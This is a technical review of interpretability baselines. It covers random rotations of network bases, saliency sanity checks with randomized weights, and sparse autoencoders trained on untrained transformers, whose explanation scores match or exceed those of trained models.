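About a fifth of the unique detectors remain after a random rotation. A simple calculation suggests that a concept detected by only one unit will usually lose its detector. In a randomly rotated 256-unit layer, each new axis gives each old unit a weight of about 1/16. Suppose the units are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. If a single unit detects lamps, and its activation on them is 5 above its mean, then lamps raise the value on a typical rotated axis by only 5/16 ≈ 0.3. The top 0.5% of values on that axis start at about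 2.6, so lamps will rarely stand out.

Now suppose faces raise 30 units by 3 each. Their effect on a typical rotated axis is 3 × √30/16 ≈ 1.0, and on the most affected of the 256 axes it is almost 3, so some rotated axes will detect faces. If real layers behave like this, the detectors that survive rotation respond to concepts that affect many units at once, and they are evidence about the layer as a whole.

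The same calculation implies that several rotated axes may detect the same widespread concept. The number of unique detectors would then fall more sharply than the number of axes that detect any concept. The 80% figure refers to unique detectors, so it probably isn't the share of units whose labels depend on the natural basis.

The test also misses concepts that Broden doesn't label. Zhou and colleagues point out that Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and that a unit for the legs of wooden stools might overlap too little with "chair" to count as a detector. Such gaps lower the count both before and after the rotation, so they bias the comparison only if rotated axes match unlabelled concepts more often than units do. This is possible because Broden's concepts all correspond to English words, and a rotated axis might respond to a consistent visual property that has no everyday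 name.

The rotation also changes the distribution of activations. After a ReLU, a unit's activation is never negative and is zero at many positions. The activation along a rotated axis is a sum of 256 positive and negative terms, so it is almost never exactly zero. In the two-unit table, six of the twelve original activations are zero, while two of the twelve rotated ones are zero and three are negative. A sparse unit's highest values may come from one kind of input, but a dense sum can reach a high value in many unrelated ways. Some of the fall in the detector count may therefore come from the loss of sparsity, which any random mixing would cause.

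Adding a ReLU to the rotated axes wouldn't remove this problem, because the mask depends only on the top 0.5% of values, which a ReLU leaves in the same order. A more informative control would use sparsely activating directions away from the unit axes, such as those found by independent component analysis. If these directions matched as many concepts as the units, sparsity would be the better explanation, but if they matched far fewer, some other property of the unit axes would have to explain the difference.

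### Why an architecture might favour unit axes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain which layers have a reason to line up features with units. Word embeddings are their example of a layer that has no such reason. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that read them are multiplied by its inverse, the network computes the same function, but every coordinate means something different. Such a layer has no privileged basis, and neither does a transformer's residual stream.

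A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. In the two-unit layer, the first lamp has activations (10, 0), and a ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the rotation comes before the ReLU, the activations become (6, −8), the ReLU turns them into (6, 0), and reversing the rotation gives (3.6, 4.8) instead of the original (10, 0). Convolutional layers such as conv5 have this kind of nonlinearity.

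In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated a layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze the layer, and retrained everything after it, working through the network layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the errors were similar to those of a network whose frozen layers had random weights. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy because they rotated the features after the nonlinearity, where the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation.

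These results show that the unit axes matter to the computation, but they don't explain why units would correspond to concepts. Klindt and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Before a ReLU, the inputs to two units can fall in any of four quadrants. The ReLU doesn't change the quadrant where both are positive, sends the one where both are negative to zero, and flattens the other two onto the axes. Only one of the two units is active in each flattened quadrant, so it has to represent those inputs by itself. Klindt and colleagues therefore predicted that units that are often active alone would be easier to interpret. In the layer they studied, units whose activity was more correlated with the rest of the layer had less similar top images. This fits the prediction, although a correlation in one layer can't show that the ReLU was the cause.

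*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives more direct evidence about the cause. Bird built small image autoencoders with a nonlinearity that acts along a chosen set of directions instead of the unit axes. In one example, a layer with 24 units had 48 such directions. He swept a narrow cone through the activation space and measured the share of activations inside it at each angle. After training, activations clustered around the chosen directions or their opposites, not around the unit axes, and this clustering was absent before training. Since Bird avoided other components that could favour particular axes, the nonlinearity is the likely cause. However, the networks are tiny, and the experiment measures only where activations cluster, while a cluster on an axis need not correspond to a concept.

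Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but doesn't guarantee it. Superposition works against this alignment, because a layer with more features than units can't have a separate unit for each feature. So even when the architecture favours units, whether they are more interpretable than other directions has to be tested in each layer.

### Batch normalization

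Bau and colleagues trained another version of the scene-classifying AlexNet with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training. This version was slightly more accurate than the original (50.5% versus 50.0%), but its conv5 layer had significantly fewer unique detectors. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many units have labels.

Their intuition is that batch normalization "whitens" the activations. Fully whitened activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so their distribution looks much the same along every axis. Bau and colleagues suggest that this lets the network rotate its axes easily during training, with an effect like a random rotation.

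There are reasons to doubt this. Standard batch normalization rescales each channel separately and doesn't remove correlations between channels, so it only partly whitens a layer. It also leaves in place the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. In the same paper, the ResNets, which use batch normalization throughout, had more unique detectors than any other architecture. They were also much deeper and wider than AlexNet, so this comparison doesn't rule out that batch normalization reduces the number of detectors. A better test would be to rotate the batch-normalized AlexNet. If training had already scrambled its axes, a further random rotation should remove few of its detectors.

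### Units compared with other directions since 2017

Later work on vision networks supports a moderate version of the 2017 conclusion. Klindt and colleagues, who had found directions with more coherent top images than units, also added up pairs of units in the same layer. Most sums had less similar top images than the better unit of the pair. This doesn't by itself show an advantage for units, because a sum would score below the better of its two units two times out of three even if sums and units were equally interpretable on average and their scores were independent. A good fraction of the sums scored higher than both of their units, which is more telling because it would be surprising if the unit axes were the best ones available.

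Another approach is to compare networks. If two networks trained from different random starting points learn the same axes, those axes are unlikely to be arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests this by gradually rotating one network's basis, as Bau and colleagues did, and measuring how well its axes still match another network's. Across different architectures and training datasets, the unit axes matched better than chance.

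Brown and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They matched the units of independently trained networks as closely as possible and found that the correlation between partners barely rose with network width. Except at the smallest widths, partners were less correlated in trained networks than in networks with random weights. Both findings can be true, because unit axes can match better than rotated axes within trained networks even when those networks have less similar units overall than random ones.

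*Contravariance Theory* (2026) suggests that networks share axes because hard tasks may have so few good solutions that networks which perform well must match even in their single units. Because this argument relies on nonlinearities that act on each unit separately, it would not apply to the residual stream.

The residual stream nevertheless has slightly special axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues studied 12 language models. For each target, such as a unit in another model or the grammatical correctness of a sentence, they found the axis that correlated best with it on one set of examples and measured that axis's correlation on another set. They did this for the unit axes, random rotations, and a rotation optimized to match the targets.

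When the targets were units of another model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the unit axes and 0.25 for randomly rotated axes. This difference is small, but the unit axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.016 to 0.027. The unit axes also beat the random ones by an average of 0.018 to 0.054 on linguistic targets, which included word endings, syntax, and ratings of how pleasant a word's meaning is. The optimized rotation beat the unit axes for every model on every target, so units in this part of a language model are slightly better than random directions but clearly worse than the best ones.

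This may help explain why the two reports on Pythia-70M disagreed about the residual stream. An advantage this small would be hard to detect with the 150 or fewer features scored for each type of direction.

Training seems to create most of the advantage. In Pythia models of five sizes, de Varda and colleagues found that the average gap between unit and rotated axes grew from 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, to 0.014 by the end of training. They suggest that Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, may be responsible. It scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the residual stream's coordinates differently from other directions even though the architecture does not. They didn't test this by training models with another algorithm.

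In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tuning of single neurons matters in brains and artificial networks. De Varda and colleagues report that in later work by Khosla's group, the unit axes of convolutional networks were much closer to the best axes than those of language models were. This fits the large fall in the number of AlexNet's detectors and the tie in BERT, although those two experiments used different scores.

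*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict the results on language models. It compares copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and finds that the rotation mapping one copy's residual stream onto another's looks uniformly random. Part of the evidence is that the rotation's distance from the identity matrix is close to √(2 × 512) = 32, the value expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

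However, two models with the same axes in a different order would give almost the same distance. Each unit that changes places adds 2 to the squared distance, so reordering all 512 units also gives √(2 × 512) = 32. The paper also cites as evidence that the rotation's eigenvalues are spread around a circle, as they would be for a random rotation, but the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are spread almost as evenly. A small preference for shared axes could therefore exist in the Pythia models without showing up in the distance or the eigenvalues. De Varda and colleagues matched each target to the best of all the axes, so the order made no difference to their results.

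## Scoring the units of an untrained vision network

A rotation changes which directions count as axes but keeps the learned weights, so it can't show how much of a layer's structure came from training. To find that out, researchers randomize the weights and keep the architecture, images and scoring the same. Any detectors that remain must come from the architecture and the image statistics.

### Randomizing weights to test saliency maps

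This baseline is best known for its use in testing saliency maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) argued that such a map can help with debugging a model only if it depends on the model's parameters. Their simplest example is the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient-based explanation of f is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

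Their test compares a trained network's map for an image with the map for the same image after one of these changes:

- **Complete randomization:** reinitialize every weight in the network.
- **Cascading randomization:** start with the layer nearest the output and randomize one more layer at each step, working back towards the input.
- **Independent randomization:** randomize a single layer and keep all the others.

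Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of the two maps in several ways, including the rank correlation of their pixels. A companion test compares maps from a model trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the main finding was that some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave maps that depended on neither the model's parameters nor its training data. People looking at the maps could easily miss this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that an edge detector's output can look coherent while having nothing to do with the model's decision.

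Whether a particular method passes the test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Training on these pictures encourages a network to rely on one object over the other, which random initialization does not. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its maps of the trained network highlighted the relevant object and looked different from its maps of a random network.

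Passing the randomization test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The map could still highlight regions the model doesn't rely on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* nevertheless takes the low similarity between its maps before and after randomization as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions.

Unit 5 of a random network has no particular relation to unit 5 of a trained one, so researchers adapt the same test for units by comparing how many get labels, and which labels, instead of comparing them one by one. A saliency map that stays the same in this test is a poor explanation of the trained model, but if an untrained network has as many texture detectors as a trained one, those units may really detect textures, although training doesn't explain why.

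### Network dissection's untrained AlexNet

Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they dissected. They plot its results in several charts but don't discuss them. The random network comes last in the chart of architectures, after every trained network, and the bars there appear to be ordered from the most unique detectors to the fewest. It also comes last in the chart of training tasks, after ten self-supervised AlexNets, which learned from unlabelled data through tasks such as colouring grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles.

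The charts don't give a count for the untrained network, but the counts for neighbouring networks give an idea of the scale. The group's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, published lists of labelled units for many of the networks. *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, the list for one of the weaker self-supervised AlexNets, contains mostly textures such as "veined" and "chequered", with exceptions including "sky" and "ball pit". The list for a stronger self-supervised network has 48 labelled units covering 21 concepts. If the untrained network's bar is the shortest in the chart, it had at most 13 unique detectors. An AlexNet trained on scenes had 40 unique detectors for objects alone, spread over 81 units, according to an MIT CSAIL workshop presentation.

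Chance can't explain any detectors found in the untrained network. An untrained unit's mask is as large as a trained one's, and a mask of that size placed at random would fall far short of the cut-off. An untrained unit that passes must therefore respond to something in the images that correlates with the concept.

A labelled unit may be detecting something very simple. In a trained AlexNet's first layer, a unit computes a weighted sum of the colours in a patch 11 pixels wide, which is far too small to show most objects. MIT CSAIL's list for this layer has 13 labelled units out of 96. The labels cover four colours, two textures and one object, "sky", which has an IoU of 0.06. The sky unit presumably responds to smooth patches of a certain colour, and a random filter could do the same. Some of network dissection's "object" labels therefore don't require recognizing an object.

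### When detectors appear during training

Bau and colleagues also dissected snapshots of AlexNet's conv5 layer as it learned to classify scenes. Object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training images. The standard version of the network trained for 300,000 iterations.

The table shows what this growth consists of, using MIT CSAIL's lists for conv5 at iterations 12,164, 1,200,818 and 2,400,818, and for an early snapshot of conv4, the layer before conv5.

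| Layer | Iterations | Labelled units | Unique concepts | Units per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv4 | 1,108 | 166 of 384 (43%) | 20 | 8.3 |
| conv5 | 12,164 | 88 of 256 (34%) | 29 | 3.0 |
| conv5 | 1,200,818 | 102 of 256 (40%) | 64 | 1.6 |
| conv5 | 2,400,818 | 99 of 256 (39%) | 61 | 1.6 |

Between the first two conv5 snapshots, the number of labelled units rose by only 16%, while the number of unique concepts more than doubled. After iteration 12,164, training mostly added variety in the concepts. Counting only labelled units would have missed most of the change, which is a good reason to compare a trained network with its baseline on unique concepts as well.

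The early labels are also simpler. At iteration 12,164, grass, sky and snowy mountains accounted for 29 of the 88 labelled units in conv5. The 88 units covered 29 unique concepts, made up of 16 objects, nine textures, two scenes, one material and one colour. None was a part, although a unit for heads narrowly missed the cut-off. By iteration 1,200,818, the labels included wheels, heads and crosswalks. In conv4, many units already had the label "grass" at iteration 1,108, after about an eighth of a pass through the training images. Broden classifies grass as an object, but a unit can detect much of it from colour and fine texture.

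Accounts of the order in which concepts appear differ slightly. Bau and colleagues found no evidence that conv5 units become texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors, but their project page describes units changing from detectors of low-level patterns or simple concepts, such as "road", into detectors of complex ones, such as "car". The histories of individual units support a limited version of this description. Zhou and colleagues report that units 74 and 108 both detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes respectively. At iteration 12,164, unit 74 was already labeled "car" while unit 108 was still labeled "road". Other units settled early. Unit 138 detected snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, and unit 79 had the texture label "lined" both at iteration 12,164 and more than a million iterations later.

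These snapshots suggest which labels need the least training, and those labels are the first to suspect when an untrained network appears to have detectors. The snapshots can't replace an untrained network, because a network learns a lot even in 1,108 iterations.

### What random filters can do

A convolutional network with random weights can still produce output useful for recognizing objects. In *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier on the output of random filters. The classifier recognized almost 63% of the pictures in Caltech-101, which has 101 categories of objects, compared with just over 65% when they trained the filters too. The result depended on choosing suitable nonlinearities and pooling, which combines a filter's outputs at neighbouring positions.

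Saxe and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained why. Even with random weights, some architectures that combine convolution and pooling respond selectively to particular spatial frequencies, wherever the pattern appears. For example, suppose a filter has two random weights, 0.9 and −0.7, and bright pixels have the value 1 and dark pixels −1. On a uniformly bright area, the filter outputs 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. On fine stripes, it outputs 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 at one position and −1.6 at the next. After a ReLU, and pooling that keeps the larger of two neighbouring values, the output is 1.6 anywhere on the stripes, so the untrained filter works as a simple stripe detector. If the second weight were 0.7, the filter would respond more strongly to uniformly bright areas.

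This mechanism makes texture labels such as "banded" and "lined" plausible for untrained units. The classification result is less informative about individual units, because a classifier can combine weak information from all of them, as it did in the rotated AlexNet.

Comparisons between networks and brains need an untrained control for similar reasons. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained...* notes that a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training. The paper therefore measures how much training changes networks' similarity to the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects.

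### Face-selective and number-selective units

Two papers from 2021 make stronger claims about single units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek and colleagues gave a randomly initialized AlexNet pictures of faces and several other kinds of object. They called a unit face-selective if its average response was significantly higher for faces than for the other classes. A small minority of units qualified. The comparison pictures included scrambled faces, which rule out units that respond only to the overall brightness of a face. A classifier could detect faces from the face-selective units' responses alone.

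Kim and colleagues, in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, showed pictures of dots to an untrained network. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation changed significantly with the number of dots but not with the set of pictures. The sets controlled for different visual properties, such as the dots' size and total area. Kim and colleagues traced the selectivity to combinations of simpler units whose activity steadily rises or falls as dots are added.

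Both papers count each position in a channel as a separate unit. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels with 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 units. If none of them had a real preference, about 433 would still pass a test at the 0.01 level, and about 43 would pass at the 0.001 level. All 169 positions in a channel share one filter, so false positives tend to come in groups, which makes their number vary more between random networks. Retesting on new pictures would remove most false positives, since we would expect only about four of the 433 to pass again at the 0.01 level.

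Zhang and Wu (2020) made a criticism of this kind in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, responding to an earlier report of number-selective units in a network trained to recognize objects. They argued that the report used too few pictures for so many units, and that the same analysis would find number-selective units in any randomly initialized network. On this view, finding such units without training is a reason to doubt the test, whereas Kim and colleagues interpret it as evidence that a sense of number can arise without learning.

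A small sample also weakens the number test. A unit passes only if the set of pictures has no significant effect, and with few pictures a real effect can easily fail to reach significance. Some units may therefore pass only because the sample was too small to detect the effect.

Low-level image statistics are harder to rule out than chance because they produce the same result on new pictures. For example, if the total area of the dots stays constant, their total edge length grows with the square root of their number. Going from 4 dots to 16 doubles the edge length, so a unit that responds to edges will appear to respond to number. Making the dots smaller to keep edge length constant cuts the total area to a quarter. Using several sets of pictures helps, but every set leaves some property that changes with number. Faces raise the same difficulty, since scrambling a face preserves its brightness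 but destroys its outline and its arrangement of light and dark areas, and a random unit may respond to either. Baek and colleagues also found untrained units selective for objects other than faces, which suggests that random filters produce preferences for many kinds of picture.

A unit described as "selective" can have a real but weak preference. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed, and faces raise them by 0.4 standard deviations on average. With 200 faces and 200 other pictures, the difference is four standard errors, so the unit easily passes at the 0.001 level. But a randomly chosen face activates it more than a randomly chosen other picture only 61% of the time. In a large collection where 1% of pictures show faces, only about 3% of the pictures in the unit's top 0.5% by activation would show faces. Network dissection would be very unlikely to count this unit as a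 face detector.

### Which concepts need training

Textures and colours are the categories an untrained vision network can most plausibly reproduce. A random filter can respond most strongly to stripes or a particular colour, and both kinds of label are common in the first layer and in weakly trained networks. An untrained network may also reproduce a few object and scene labels, such as sky, grass and snowy mountains, because colour and texture identify much of their area.

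There is no comparable evidence for units that detect parts, or objects that have to be recognized by shape. In the scene-trained AlexNet, conv5 still had no part labels at iteration 12,164, and the self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The face-selective units are the closest example in untrained networks, but the papers on selectivity tested units' average preferences among a few controlled kinds of picture, not whether their strongest activations fall on faces in ordinary photographs.

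## Training sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Researchers can score the units of an untrained vision network directly, but to get latents from a transformer they first have to train a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder can learn a lot even if the transformer has learned nothing, so the baseline for latents is a new autoencoder trained in the usual way on the activations of a transformer with random weights.

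### Shuffling the weights of a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues ran the first control of this kind on a one-layer transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 latents for the layer's 512 MLP neurons. For the control, they shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations.

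Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired in recognizable contexts, such as code or LaTeX, but only on seemingly arbitrary parts. Bricken and colleagues couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the dataset's token distribution does by itself.

The automated scores seemed to show the opposite, with a higher median for the shuffled transformer than for the trained one. Anthropic's language model Claude produced these scores, which are rank correlations, by simulation. It used 49 examples to explain each latent and 60 others, each nine tokens long, to test the explanation.

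The mix of latents explains this. Bricken and colleagues classed a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from the top of its activation range. The shuffled transformer had more of these latents, and they responded more exclusively to their token, even at their weakest activations. This made them very easy to predict. Among the other latents, the trained transformer's scored higher than the shuffled transformer's, which scored about as well as ordinary polysemantic neurons.

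As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of the shuffled transformer's latents are single-token and score 0.8, and the rest score 0.1. Suppose 20% of the trained transformer's latents are single-token and score 0.7, and the rest score 0.4. The median is then 0.8 for the shuffled transformer and 0.4 for the trained one, even though the trained transformer's harder latents, the ones that aren't single-token, score much higher.

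Human ratings favoured the trained transformer, but part of this advantage comes from the rating scheme. The maximum rating was 14 points, three of which depended on whether the latent's effect on the next token fitted the explanation. The shuffled transformer's latents scored zero on these three points, so even a perfect single-token latent could score only 11. The median rating in the trained transformer was 12.

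Bricken and colleagues also tested whether Claude could use a latent's explanation to predict which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. They gave Claude the explanation and 100 tokens, half chosen at random and half from among those the latent promotes most. Claude's median accuracy was 74% for the trained transformer's latents, 53% for its neurons, and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled transformer's latents.

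This test clearly separates the two transformers because the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, not on the weights that later turn them into predictions. Any agreement between what activates a latent and what it promotes must therefore come from the transformer. But shuffled output weights would push the result to chance no matter how meaningful the latents were, so the 50% result is weak evidence about their quality.

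### Five versions of each transformer

A one-layer transformer is a very simple language model, so the result might not have carried over to larger ones. Heap and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, training autoencoders on five versions of each model.

| Version | Transformer weights | Token embeddings | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
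| Trained | Trained | Trained | Everything |
| Step 0 | As they were before the first training step | As they were before the first training step | The architecture, the original scale of the weights, and a fixed vector for each token |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the trained mean and variance | The architecture, the trained scale of the weights, and a fixed vector for each token |
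| Redrawn, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained | The same, plus any similarity between the vectors of related tokens |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence of a token | The trained weights, but no fixed vector for any token |

Redrawn matrices with the same mean and variance as the trained ones keep their scale, because the squared entries of a matrix with n entries, mean μ and variance σ² add up to n(μ² + σ²). Training can change the size of the weights a lot, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer in the residual stream. If the scales were not matched, a difference between the trained and random models might reflect only the size of their weights.

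Redrawing weights is slightly more destructive than the shuffling that Bricken and colleagues used. If a matrix has the entries 0, 0, 0 and 2, shuffling rearranges them but keeps all four values. Redrawing replaces them with four values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, so the result would probably have no zeros and no entry as large as 2. Redrawing therefore tends to remove the few unusually large weights that a trained matrix may have, which shuffling preserves. Both methods destroy the arrangement of the weights, which should contain most of what the model has learned.

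The versions are most useful when compared in pairs. The two redrawn versions differ only in whether they keep the trained embeddings, so comparing them shows whether trained embeddings raise the scores. Step 0 and the version with redrawn embeddings are both fully random, so a difference in their scores would mainly reflect the scale of the weights.

The noise control, which tests the scorer, does not remove all structure from the input. A trained transformer's activations can still encode a token's approximate position in a passage, even if they don't encode which token it is. Heap and colleagues show five passages for each of two noise-control latents in layer 28 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. All ten passages begin at a start-of-document marker, so these latents may respond to position. The explanations for these latents mention only punctuation and types of word, so they score near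 chance whether or not the latents follow a pattern.

### Training and scoring the autoencoders

Heap and colleagues trained each autoencoder on the residual stream at one layer, using 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a large collection of web text. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k = 32 largest latents for each token, with 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. The smallest Pythia model, with 512 residual stream dimensions, therefore had 32,768 latents per autoencoder, and the largest, with 4,096 dimensions, had 262,144.

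The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activate it. The researchers then scored each explanation by AUROC on fuzzing, which tests it on marked tokens, and detection, which tests it on whole passages.

An average over 100 latents is fairly precise, even though 100 is a tiny fraction of 262,144. Heap and colleagues show 16 randomly sampled latents from the largest trained model, whose fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the other latents vary as much, the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.011, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.016.

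### Scores by model size and layer

In most settings, all three randomized versions scored about as well as the trained model, and only the noise control was near chance. An online summary of the paper by Heap and colleagues gives these fuzzing scores for the largest model:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Redrawn, excluding embeddings | 0.87 |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | 0.87 |
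| Step 0 | 0.88 |
| Noise control | 0.50 |

On these figures, the randomized versions score at least 0.08 higher than the trained one, a gap of about five standard errors. A researcher who used the score to choose the most interpretable model would choose an untrained one. The trained embeddings don't appear to raise the score, since the two redrawn versions have the same score. The trained scale of the weights doesn't appear to raise it either, since step 0 scores as well without it.

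The noise control scored 0.50, which shows that the procedure can fail. The latents of the randomized versions must therefore follow patterns in the text that the explanations partly capture, even though training did not create those patterns.

The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in Pythia-70M and narrowed in larger models. Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with the one-layer experiment, in which the automated scores also differed between trained and random weights. In that experiment, however, the random weights had the higher median score, so a score can distinguish trained models from random ones and still be misleading as a measure of learning.

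Scores also rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the autoencoders for larger models have more latents, so each latent covers fewer inputs and is easier to describe. The rise can't by itself show that larger models learn cleaner features, because larger random models also score better.

In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, fuzzing and detection scores both tended to fall from the early layers to the later ones. The one-billion-parameter model had no such overall decline. The trained and randomized versions of each model had similar curves, so the resemblance does not depend on the choice of layer or score.

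### Latents behind the averages

A latent's score can be only loosely related to whether it has a good explanation, as shown by individual latents from the Pythia-6.9B examples that Heap and colleagues published. "Redrawn" here means the version that keeps the trained embeddings.

| Version | Layer | Where the latent fires in the examples | Explanation, in short | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
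| Trained | 4 | "Black" | The colour black, describing a noun or product | 0.993 |
| Trained | 28 | Part of the name "Procter & Gamble" | Fragments of words, often function words or prefixes | 0.713 |
| Redrawn | 16 | "record" | The word "record", as a document or an achievement | 0.969 |
| Redrawn | 12 | The end of "haunted", "undaunted" and "headhunted" | The token "ol", often as a suffix | 0.926 |
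| Noise control | 28 | Assorted tokens | Punctuation, function words and determiners | 0.435 |

The trained latent in layer 28 has an obvious theme, but its explanation misses the theme, so it gets a mediocre score. The explanation for the redrawn latent in layer 12 names the wrong token but still scores 0.926, perhaps because it mentions suffixes. If the marked token in an activating passage is always the end of a longer word, and the marks in the other passages fall on all sorts of tokens, a scoring model can do well by looking for word endings.

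A similar error affects another redrawn latent in layer 12, which fires on "hand". Three of its five passages use the word in the phrase "on the other hand". The explanation describes parts of the body and objects held in the hand, but the latent still gets a fuzzing score of 0.917. An explanation can therefore get an excellent score when it identifies the right word but misdescribes its meaning in most of the examples.

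The examples also suggest that the trained model's scores fall with depth. Four trained latents from layers 0 and 4 average 0.94, while four from layers 24 and 28 average 0.71. In layers 0 to 12, eight trained latents average 0.92 and eight redrawn ones average 0.83, but this difference has a standard error of about 0.05 and could be due to chance. If the difference held in a larger sample, the trained model's lower overall score would come from its later layers, whose features Heap and colleagues describe as more complex and abstract.

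A trained model and a random model could have similar average scores for how easy their latents are to explain, even if the scores differ by layer. The trained model's early layers could have simple latents that are easy to explain, and its later layers could have more interesting ones that are hard to explain, while the random model's latents are moderately difficult to explain in every layer.

### Reconstruction and recovered loss

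Researchers also judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the activations. A standard measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

If the activations have a variance of 100 and the mean squared error is 20, the explained variance is 0.8. Heap and colleagues found that explained variance was similar for trained and randomized models, as was the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations. Both measures were clearly lower for the noise control, which makes sense because its activations have fewer recurring patterns for a dictionary to learn.

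The two redrawn versions were closer to the trained model than step 0 was. This suggests that the scale of the weights affects how easily an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations. Larger weights let each layer add more to the residual stream relative to the embeddings, which could change the structure of the activations as well as their size. Scaling all the activations equally would not change the explained variance.

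Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. It is still a useful check on whether the autoencoder describes the activations it was given.

Another common measure is the share of the model's loss that the autoencoder recovers. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The researcher measures it three times: with the original activations, with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place, and with the activations removed, for instance by setting them to zero. The score is

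loss recovered = (L_removed − L_reconstructed) / (L_removed − L_original)

Suppose a trained model's loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 11.0 with the activations removed and 3.8 with the reconstruction. The score is (11.0 − 3.8)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 7.2/8.0 = 90%. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main autoencoder recovered 79% of the loss reduction provided by the MLP layer in their one-layer transformer.

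The score is meaningless in a random model because the model's predictions are useless to begin with. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability yields a loss of ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8. Suppose a random model has a loss of 10.90 normally and 10.88 with the activations removed. If the loss is 10.91 with the reconstruction, the score is −0.03/−0.02 = 150%. If it is 10.87, the score is 0.01/−0.02 = −50%, so a difference of only 0.04 in the loss changes the score by 200 percentage points.

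This is why Heap and colleagues treat the measure as informative only for the trained model. The measure is not a fair comparison of how good the autoencoders are, but it is still informative that a trained model has useful predictions for an autoencoder to preserve and a random one does not.

### Seeds, tokens and hyperparameters

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment to see whether their choices had caused the result.

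| Check | Model | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 70M | Five seeds | Gave the uncertainty of each measure |
| More training text | 70M and 410M | 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million | Similar behaviour |
| Less training text | 1B | 1 million tokens | Much poorer reconstruction; explanation scores slightly lower in the earliest layers and falling sharply with depth |
| Size and sparsity | 160M | 16 to 128 latents per dimension, and k from 16 to 32 | Stable measures, with the versions in the same order |
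| A very small autoencoder | 1B | Two latents per dimension, and k = 4 | Clearly poorer reconstruction, but similar explanation scores |

Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text still did not separate trained models from random ones. This counts against the objection that the two looked alike only because the autoencoders were trained on too little text to find more than crude features.

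The very small autoencoder had 1/32 as many latents per dimension as the standard one and could use only four of them for each token, so it described the activations much less accurately. But its explanation scores were close to those of the standard autoencoders on both trained and randomized models. So besides being insensitive to training, the score can miss a large difference between two autoencoders for the same model, because it tests each sampled latent separately and does not measure how much of the activations the whole dictionary accounts for.

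Explanation scores revealed the undertrained autoencoder's poor quality in later layers, but hardly at all in the earliest ones. A researcher who looked only at an early layer could therefore mistake a badly undertrained autoencoder for a good one.

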